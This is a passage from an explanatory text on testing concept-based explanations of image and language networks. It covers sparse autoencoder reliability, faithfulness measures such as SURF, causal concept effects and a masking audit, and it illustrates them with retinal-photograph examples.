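| Entry | Direction | Amount before TopK | Amount after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysm | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Haemorrhage | (0, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Glare | (0, 0, 1) | 1.30 | 0 |
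| Fatty deposit | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.58 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), or about (2, 0.95, 1.26), which is close to the original.

The first three entries could have rebuilt the activation exactly, with the amounts 2, 0.9 and 1.3. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty would still have a lower loss with two entries. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.36 for the two entries and 0.42 for the three. The two-entry version describes the photograph as microaneurysms with a fatty deposit, and the three-entry version describes it as microaneurysms with a haemorrhage and glare. Training favours the shorter description, but the loss doesn't depend on which description is true of the photograph.

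### What the settings change

Users have to choose the layer, the size of the dictionary, the number of active entries and the training data, and each choice affects which features they find.

The concepts a user can find depend on the layer they search. In image networks, early layers tend to represent simple shapes and textures, while later layers tend to represent whole objects. Finding microaneurysms may therefore require a different layer than finding "moderate disease".

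A larger dictionary tends to contain more specific features. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 entries for every number in the activation, which gave 73,728 entries for one language model, far too many to inspect by hand.

Allowing more active entries improves the reconstruction but makes each input harder to describe. The number of active entries also affects how reliably an entry detects its feature. Using *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a trade-off between entries that are active only when their feature is present and entries that are active whenever it is present. Either extreme would be unsafe for a doctor, because the first would miss lesions and the second would raise false alarms.

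The entries in a dictionary depend on the training data because they are learned by reducing the average reconstruction error. An entry for a lesion that appears in one photograph in 100,000 would reduce that error very little, so the dictionary may never include one. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that even small changes to the dataset can significantly change the dictionary of a vision model's SAE.

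### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If an SAE found the features that a network uses, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

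Two SAEs with 32,768 entries each for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 entries each for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single training run misses features that a person could understand.

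The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more entries could be active. It rose with longer training, and SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. Comparisons within that collection could therefore overstate how much independently trained SAEs agree.

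Dictionaries trained from different seeds may disagree partly because users stop training when the reconstruction looks good, before the dictionaries have settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving within 20 passes through the data. By then, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones, but their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended at 2.44 times the random level.

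In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked what the missing features have in common. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

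The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's lower figures because the studies used different networks and dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

They also found that the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. For example, two arrows at right angles can describe any position on a sheet of paper. Turning both by 60 degrees gives a pair that can describe the same sheet, but one of the original arrows now has no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Comparing the arrows individually would make a feature seem missing, although no information has been lost. In such a case, the separate concepts that someone names within the region are not reproducible even though the region is.

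One remedy is to pool the features of several SAEs, remove duplicates and start a new SAE from the features that recur most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. But selecting for stability favours frequent features, so for retinal photographs it could discard the feature for a rare lesion.

*Archetypal SAE* limits the directions an SAE can learn by requiring each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. An ordinary SAE can place an entry anywhere, including far from anything the network produces. Traditional dictionary methods are more stable than ordinary SAEs but reconstruct the data less well, and the restriction is meant to combine their stability with the SAE's better reconstruction. It reduces the instability but doesn't eliminate it. The restriction can also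 prevent the SAE from isolating a concept. If every photograph with microaneurysms also showed haemorrhages, no average of their activations could contain microaneurysms alone.

Stability would not prove that the features are right, because every seed could lead to the same mistake.

### Features that split or swallow each other

Enlarging a dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is known as feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one entry for haemorrhages, while a larger one might have separate entries for small, large and flame-shaped haemorrhages. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the number of concepts counted in the network depends on the dictionary's size.

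Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a known example in which an SAE has one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The first entry may stay inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L, because the second already accounts for it.

The sparsity penalty encourages the entry for a general concept to stop responding to special cases that have their own entries. Suppose "lesion" has the direction (1, 0) and "haemorrhage", a type of lesion, adds (0, 1), so a photograph with a haemorrhage has the activation (1, 1). Using both entries adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. If the haemorrhage entry points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can rebuild the activation alone and adds only 1.41. The "lesion" entry then responds to every lesion except haemorrhages. The photographs that activate it most strongly would all show lesions, so the label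 "lesion" would look correct, and a doctor would read its zero on a photograph with a large haemorrhage as "no lesion".

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent this by training nested dictionaries together. The first few entries have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so does each of a series of longer lists, each containing the one before, up to the full dictionary. This encourages the early entries to represent general concepts.

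Evidence on whether Matryoshka SAEs recover the right features is mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some of which could occur only when a broader one was present. Of the five SAE designs they compared, Matryoshka matched the known features best, though it reconstructed the activations poorly. Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark with different settings and another measure of recovery. In their comparison, Matryoshka came last of four designs, behind BatchTopK, which it had beaten in the first study.

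### How a feature gets its name

To work out what a feature represents, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the top 20 photographs all show haemorrhages, "haemorrhage" is a reasonable guess. But the strongest examples can be misleading, because the same feature may respond weakly to something else in thousands of other photographs. For this reason, Korznikov and colleagues inspected features of an image model at several levels of activation, including the median.

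If the inputs already have labels, an enrichment test can suggest a name for a feature by checking whether a label is more common among the inputs that activate the feature than among all inputs. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs show haemorrhages. A random 100 would include about five of them, so a feature whose top 100 photographs include 40 is enriched eightfold. That is very unlikely to be chance, but "haemorrhage" would still be a poor name for the feature because the other 60 photographs show no haemorrhage. The significance threshold also has to be much stricter than p < 0.01, because with 16,384 features and 100 labels, about 16,000 feature-label pairs would pass by chance alone.

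Language models now write most of the names for features in large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model 40 text passages that activated a feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a language model the description and a mixture of passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out that half. Its accuracy is the description's score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

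A description's fluency is a poor guide to its score. A description of percentage symbols used for proportions scored 0.97. One of punctuation marks or short words that connect or separate clauses was worded just as confidently but scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A language model will produce a sensible phrase for almost any set of passages, so a reader who sees only the phrase can't tell whether it predicts anything.

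A name can also score highly when it is too broad. Suppose haemorrhages appear in 5% of photographs, but a feature named "haemorrhage" responds only to those next to the optic disc, which appear in 1%. The test uses 50 photographs that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The judge gets the first 50 right. Only about two of the other 50 contain a haemorrhage, so the judge makes about two mistakes and the name scores 0.98, even though the feature does not respond to four out of five photographs with haemorrhages. If the 50 inactive photographs all showed haemorrhages elsewhere on the retina, the score would drop to 0.5. Tests should therefore include inputs that fit the name but do not activate the feature.

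### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

Researchers have often treated good reconstruction and high description scores as evidence that SAEs find real features. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether that evidence is strong enough, first with artificial data and then with language models.

For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active entries. The study measured reconstruction by explained variance:

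**explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)**

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average activation scores 0. A true feature counted as recovered if some dictionary entry pointed in nearly the same direction.

In the easier setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the more realistic setting, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

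Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the rest. This matters for discovery because the features nobody has named yet may well be rare. However, the features in this test occurred independently, unlike those in real networks. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions of TopK again came close to the trained one.

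Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions stay random, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions stay random, so the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

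The tests measured whether a language model could describe the features (interpretability), whether the single best feature could detect a concept such as sentiment (probing), and whether changing features could change one fact without affecting others (editing). For example, an edit might change Paris's country to Japan but leave its language as French. The partly random versions scored close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

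These pairs don't all come from the same random version. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with fully random directions came close to the trained SAE at probing but was much worse at editing. The soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE at editing but was worse at probing. Across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of probing, and 20 of 30 of editing.

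"Soft-frozen" also allows more learning than the name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but 0.6 could be enough to detect or edit it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only slightly, to 0.68, so this extra learning doesn't fully explain the editing results.

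Some of the ties between random and trained SAEs in editing mean little, because none of the SAEs could edit facts well in those cases. The editing score averages success on the target fact and success in leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

The study therefore shows that good scores do not prove that an SAE has found real features. It does not show that trained SAEs learn nothing, or that any particular feature is meaningless. An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The later version is more cautious, criticising the evaluation methods and explicitly giving no verdict against SAEs.

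A related control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights got description scores similar to those for trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. A high average score can therefore come from features that reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

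Later work supports the criticism of the tests but also weakens the claim that trained and random SAEs are equal. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated standard tests on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with a single feature, two single-run scores had to differ by more than 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is too small to establish from one run each, and it was not significant over Korznikov and colleagues' three runs. But a test this noisy can't show that two SAEs are equally good. Two other common tests were worse, with scores that fell as the SAEs trained for longer.

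The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was probing on 113 datasets instead of five, for which a difference of 0.004 was enough. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three random versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately. Running that comparison on the 113 datasets would give a much clearer answer than the five-dataset scores.

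## Checking that the explanation reflects the computation

An explanation can name sensible concepts and still misdescribe how the network reached its output. Doctors can't catch this mistake from their knowledge of how a disease should be graded, because the network may have used different criteria. Testing an explanation for faithfulness (how well it reflects the network's computation) therefore requires comparing it with the network.

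### Turning the explanation back into a prediction

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness through a surrogate, a function that turns the explanation back into a prediction. If f(x) is the network's output for an input x, E(x) is the explanation and s is the surrogate, then

**error = average over inputs of d(f(x), s(E(x)))**

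where d measures how far apart the two outputs are. An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the network's output for every possible input. In practice, researchers average over a test set.

The result depends heavily on the surrogate. A flexible one can exploit patterns in the concept values that no reader would notice, much as a bottleneck model's output predictor exploits leakage. Kumar and Ahuja treat the surrogate as a stand-in for the reasoning a reader must do to get from the concepts to the output, so it should be as simple as possible. It should also use everything the explanation shows, including how important each concept is. The comparison should cover all the classes, not just the predicted one.

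### Deletion tests

Many researchers have instead tested their explanations by deleting concepts, from the most to the least important, and recording how quickly the network's performance falls. If it falls steeply, they conclude that the explanation ranked the concepts correctly. The test for ACE involves painting a concept's image segments grey and measuring accuracy. The test for CRAFT involves setting the amount of a concept to zero, rebuilding the activation and recording the change in the class score.

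One problem with testing an explanation by removing a concept is that nobody knows how to remove that concept and nothing else. Painting over a microaneurysm in grey also hides the vessel beside it. Setting the concept's value to zero inside the network can also change too much. Suppose the amount of "microaneurysm" in a layer is about 5 for healthy retinas and 8 for diseased ones. Removing the microaneurysms from a diseased retina would lower the amount to about 5, so setting it to 0 changes the activation far more.

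The other fault is that the altered input or activation may be unlike anything in the training data. No training image shows a retina with a flat grey disc on it, so replacing a lesion with a disc might lower the network's score because the disc is present, not because the lesion is missing. Kumar and Ahuja cite a study that exploited this weakness in explanations based on input features. The study changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, and the explanations then failed to show undesirable features that the model used on real ones. More realistic replacements would help, but they require an accurate model of real inputs.

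Both objections come from research on heatmaps. Kumar and Ahuja have shown that a deletion result is hard to interpret, but they did not run deletion tests alongside their own measure, so they have not shown how often such a result is wrong.

### A surrogate with nothing to train

Their own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), simply adds up the concepts. The surrogate's score for class i is

**ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ**

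where cᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the activation and αᵢₖ is the importance of that concept for the class. The last layer of a classifier also computes a weighted sum, apart from a constant for each class, so this surrogate can match it exactly if the explanation is right.

Two numbers then describe the mismatch. The score error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all inputs and classes, where yᵢ is the network's score. The probability error first converts the scores to probabilities, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. For one input it is

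**½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|**

which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and SURF averages it over the inputs.

For example, if an activation is (2, 1) and two classes have weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the network's scores are 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 and 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.0. An explanation that keeps only the first coordinate gives scores of 2 and 1.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 2.5 | 2.0 |
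| Surrogate's score | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Network's probability | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Surrogate's probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The top classes match, so the explanation would appear perfect if we compared only those. But the score error is (0.5 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.75, and the probability error is about 0.11.

Neither error is a sufficient check on its own. If a surrogate gave 3.5 and 3.0, the score error would be 1 but the probability error would be 0, because only the difference between the scores affects the probabilities. When there are many classes, the score error can be small while the probability error is large. Suppose a network with 101 classes gives one class a score of 10 and the others 0, and the surrogate gives them all 0. The score error is only about 0.1, since 100 of the 101 scores are right, but the probability error is 0.99.

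### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

Nobody has a collection of explanations with known faithfulness, so Kumar and Ahuja made three. The first uses each class's weights in the last layer of an image classifier as that class's only concept, which explains the layer perfectly. The second keeps these directions but assigns them random importances, and the third makes the directions random too. A sound measure should report no error for the first explanation, some error for the second, and more for the third.

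They compared their surrogate with two earlier ones, and the table gives the probability error of each. The ICE surrogate rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the network's last layer. The other is the small trained network that Yeh and colleagues use for their completeness score.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE surrogate | Trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
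| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

The two earlier surrogates ignore the importances, so they could not detect that these were random. The trained surrogate also gave the fully random explanation a far better result than the perfect one on this measure. But its score error rose from 2.0 to 168, which suggests that the training went badly and that the result is little evidence about the concepts. A surrogate that needs no training avoids this risk, which is a good reason to prefer one.

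SURF has an advantage in this check because the perfect explanation is the sum that SURF computes. Even so, the failure of the ICE surrogate is serious, because readers rely on the importances they see, and a measure that ignores them would score every ranking the same. The check also shows that agreement on the top class proves little, since SURF's surrogate still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of the images when the importances were random.

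### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods, with five concepts for each of the 101 classes in a set of object photographs. Three of these methods, ICE, CRAFT and SAEs, appeared earlier. C-SHAP is the discovery method that accompanies the completeness score, and CDISCO finds directions with another kind of matrix factorisation. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD does the same but starts from pieces of images cut out by a segmentation model.

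| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| C-SHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

The SAE had the lowest errors, but its probability error of 0.195 is still large. CRAFT's probability error was 0.878, although its surrogate's top class matched the network's for 90.6% of the images. This can happen when the surrogate gives all classes nearly equal probabilities. For example, if the network gives the top class a probability of 0.90, while the surrogate gives it 0.02 and each of the other 100 classes about 0.01, the top class is the same but the probability error is 0.88. The fully random explanation of the same network had errors of 3.17 and 0.883, so CDISCO, C-SHAP and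 CRAFT did no better than random directions with random importances.

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe images of other classes badly, but the surrogate needs a score for every class on every image. Second, most methods don't try to reproduce the scores. Some do so only by using a remainder that has no meaning to a reader, which SURF leaves out.

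The form of the importances probably also affects the results. According to the supplement to the preprint *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), the importances for ICE are TCAV scores, and those for CRAFT come from a sensitivity analysis. Neither is meant to be multiplied by a concept's amount. For MCD, the importance is the product of the class weights and the concept's direction, which is the multiplier that SURF needs. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore reflect the units of their importances rather than the quality of their concepts. Readers will still tend to combine amounts and importances, so the poor results are a fair warning against doing so with CRAFT, but they don't show that the network ignores CRAFT's concepts.

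The ranking also changed with the task and the network. In predicting attributes of celebrity faces, MCD had a lower score error than the SAE (2.83 against 3.16). In a network that estimates age from a photograph, the SAE's surrogate differed from the network's answer by 3.67 years on average, while the network's answer differed from the true age by 5.14 years. The supplement adds results for two other classifiers on the object photographs. The SAE had the lowest errors on both, but on one its probability error was 0.567, even though its score error of 0.47 was less than half that in the first network.

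SURF works only on a network's final layer, where the scores are weighted sums. For earlier layers, researchers usually report how well an SAE rebuilds the activation, but this doesn't show how much the output changes. A small error can affect the output more than a large one if later layers amplify it. Researchers can instead pass the rebuilt activation through the rest of the network and measure the loss. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* accepts this for comparing SAEs with each other, but argues that the usual loss values are hard to interpret on their own. The SAE in the benchmark was unusual, with only 505 entries and five active at a time to match the other methods, so its errors may not apply to SAEs with tens of thousands of entries.

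### How many concepts to keep

Using more concepts should make an explanation more faithful but harder to read. Earlier work mostly chose the number of concepts without testing it (10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT, for example). When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both eventually levelled off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, C-SHAP and ICE barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

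The point where the curve levels off is a sensible place to stop adding concepts, since further ones take effort to read and add little. If that point lies beyond the 32 or so concepts that participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study would accept, the user has to choose between a faithful explanation and a readable one. A longer list does not help the four methods that hardly improved.

The curves also contradict the result of an earlier deletion test, which ranked HU-MCD as more faithful than MCD. When measured with SURF, HU-MCD was more faithful only when both methods had few concepts, and MCD was more faithful when they had more.

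### Changing the concept in the world

A surrogate can reproduce the network's outputs from a concept that has no effect on them. In the earlier referral example, the surrogate could predict 90% of the referrals from microaneurysms, even though the network responded only to haemorrhages. The two lesions are confounded because the same disease produces both.

The causal concept effect is meant to separate such cases. It compares the network's average output after someone sets the concept to "present" in every input with the average after setting it to "absent":

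**effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]**

Here E is the average, and "do" means changing the concept rather than selecting inputs that already have it. In the example, the network referred 450 of the 500 patients with microaneurysms and 50 of the 500 without, a difference in referral rate of 0.8. If we could add microaneurysms to all 1,000 retinas, or remove them from all, without changing the haemorrhages, the network would refer 500 patients in either case, so the causal concept effect is 0.

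Editing an activation is a useful way to test how the rest of the network uses a direction, but it doesn't measure the effect of a real lesion. When TCAV takes a step along the direction for microaneurysms, or a user switches off an SAE feature, only the later layers respond, whereas a real microaneurysm changes the photograph, and every layer processes that change. The edited activation may also be one that no photograph would produce, and the direction may include part of another concept.

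Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, set out a way to estimate such effects for images:

1. Describe the image by its concepts and by everything else in it, such as the background.
2. Change one concept, and use a causal model of the concepts to work out which others would change as a result. Making a person older, for instance, also makes grey hair more likely.
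3. Generate a new image with the new concepts and everything else as before.
4. Run the network on the new image.

They report the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that the change alone would switch the network's answer. For a yes-or-no concept C and a yes-or-no answer it is

**P(answer would be 1 if C were set to 1 | C = 0 and answer = 0)**

The method was tested on two networks that classify photographs of celebrities, one as young or old and the other as attractive or not. Adding grey hair changed the first network's classification from "young" to "old" for 58% of the men but only 18% of the women. This difference would be worth investigating before anyone used the network.

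The table compares sufficiency scores with TCAV scores for people whom the attractiveness network classed as not attractive. The sufficiency scores include only the young people in this group, while the TCAV scores include all ages.

| Change | TCAV, women | Sufficiency, women | TCAV, men | Sufficiency, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 |

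The TCAV and sufficiency results in the first row don't necessarily conflict. TCAV counts how often a tiny step raises the score, while sufficiency is the chance that the whole change switches the answer, so arched eyebrows could raise nearly everyone's score by too little to matter. The results in the second row are harder to reconcile, because TCAV suggests that removing the arch almost never helps, yet removing it switched the answer more often than adding it did. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV scores. For example, their causal model treats make-up as a cause of arched eyebrows, so a direction learned from photographs of arched eyebrows might partly represent make-up.

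The image generator could also be at fault. Bjøru and colleagues checked by eye that it changed only the intended concept, and they describe how it can fail. Because it represents age only as "young" or "old", it may make a borderline person look younger while editing their eyebrows, and the switch would then be wrongly attributed to the eyebrows. The generator and the network were also trained on the same dataset, so if two concepts always occurred together in it, both models may have learned them as one.

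The causal model is another source of error. Adding make-up switched the answer for 41% of the women concerned when the causal model allowed make-up to alter other features, and for 35% when it treated every concept as independent. A language model had chosen the direction of many of the links in the first model. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two causal models can fit the same data but give opposite explanations, particularly for rare cases. In this experiment, though, the range of possible answers was narrow.

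An eye doctor would need an image generator that can add microaneurysms without changing the haemorrhages, and a defensible model of how the lesions cause one another. Without both, the closest substitute is to collect pairs of photographs that differ only in the lesion. Cell biologists can sometimes perturb a gene directly and measure the effect.

### An audit by masking

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits the systems that supply the concepts. The researchers divided each of 40 retinal photographs into about seven patches, made 50 copies of each photograph with different patches blacked out, and recorded how the values for "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" changed. They then trained a surrogate model built from decision trees to predict these changes from which patches were missing, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

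The concept values came from two sources: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about each photograph. The surrogate explained about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's values and 51% in Qwen2.5-VL's. MedSAM therefore responds more predictably, but a model could respond just as predictably to the wrong patches.

A more useful test measured whether a concept's value changed more when the mask hid more of the relevant evidence. For blood vessels, the vision-language model passed in all four datasets, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.71. MedSAM's correlations were statistically significant in only three of twelve combinations of dataset and concept. The vision-language model's values therefore followed the evidence more reliably, even though MedSAM's were more predictable.

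Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs, neither of which should affect a retinal concept. They measured the overlap between the explanations before and after the change on a scale from 0 to 1. With the logo, the overlap for blood vessels in MedSAM was between 0.25 and 0.43. For the vision-language model, it was 1.00 in one dataset and 0.43 in another. Anyone can repeat this test on their own system in an afternoon, without concept labels.

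The audit has the same faults as deletion tests, since no real retina has black patches, and Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that the masks may be unrealistic. Each patch covers about a seventh of the photograph, so the method can't isolate a microaneurysm. The audit also doesn't include a network that makes a diagnosis, so a good result would show that the "lesion" concept responds to lesions, but not whether any grade depends on it. The decision trees are also very different from the simple sum that Kumar and Ahuja recommend. Running the audit on a commercial model may be difficult, because an attempt with Gemini appeared to trigger the provider's usage restrictions.

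### Networks whose concept contributions add up

No separate surrogate is necessary if the network itself computes its output from the discovered concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts an SAE into an image classifier and passes only the reconstructed activation to the later layers, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct can't affect the output.

The later layers still have to be traceable. FaCT uses a type of layer called B-cos, which adds no constants. For an input a and a list of weights w of length 1, one entry of the layer's output is

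**(w · a) × |cos(w, a)|ᴮ⁻¹**

where cos(w, a) is their cosine similarity and B is a fixed number. For any given input, the second factor is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A chain of such layers is a weighted sum too. Each class score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per concept, and each concept's activation splits in the same way into contributions from the pixels. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

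On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the same B-cos networks without SAEs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used FaCT to examine a basketball picture that the network had misclassified as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores, which a heatmap had not shown.

Even an exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing the concept. Suppose B is 2, the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and two concepts have the amounts (3, 4). The cosine similarity is 1, so the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second concept to zero lowers the output by 3.92, which is more than its contribution of 3.2. This is because the cosine similarity also falls to 0.6, which reduces the weight of the first concept and leaves an output of 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08.

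Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a deletion test to support the contributions they assign to concepts. Scores fell faster when they removed concepts in order of contribution than when they followed earlier importance measures. The test has the usual faults, but the exactness of the sum doesn't depend on the test because it follows from the design. In one layer, accuracy collapsed when they removed a handful of concepts that contributed to every decision. Such concepts may be essential to the network without explaining why it preferred one class to another.

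The sum would also be exact for an SAE with random directions, so exactness doesn't make the concepts meaningful. Their names can also be wrong. When an automatic method named the concepts in the basketball picture, it labeled the one that responded to limbs "flexible". FaCT also can't explain other networks, so a hospital with an ordinary grading network would have to replace it with a FaCT model to get these explanations.

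### A test protocol

Someone who has to judge a concept-based explanation could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the rule that leads from the concepts and importances to the output. If there is none, the explanation makes no prediction that anyone could test.
2. Apply the rule to new inputs and report the score error, the probability error and the agreement on the top class. For a layer before the last, pass the rebuilt activation through the rest of the network and compare the outputs.
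3. Repeat this with random importances, then with random directions. If the errors barely grow, either the test is too weak or the explanation is no better than chance.
4. Plot the errors against the number of concepts before deciding how many to show.
5. Change the concept in the input, with an image editor or with matched pairs of photographs, and check that nothing else changed. Compare the network's response with what the explanation predicts.
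6. Add a date or a logo. The explanation should stay the same unless the network's output changes.
7. Treat a deletion test as supporting evidence only, and run it with at least two ways of removing a concept. If they rank the concepts differently, the ranking depends on the method of removal.

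## Uses in medicine and what happens when clinicians read the explanations

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to the doctor who reads it. Medicine should be one of the easier fields in which to make explanations both faithful and useful, because doctors already grade and report many diseases by named signs. Eye doctors look for particular lesions, pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands (the Gleason system), and radiologists describe the edge, shape and calcification of a lung nodule before they judge whether it is malignant. Researchers can use these signs as concepts instead of inventing their own, and some public datasets already contain expert ratings of them.

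### Where the medical vocabulary runs out

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies of software that analyses tissue slides. It notes that pathologists think about glands, dividing cells and immune cells, while most explanations mark pixels or patches. Concept methods would fit pathologists' thinking better, but they need labels from experts, who are expensive and often disagree.

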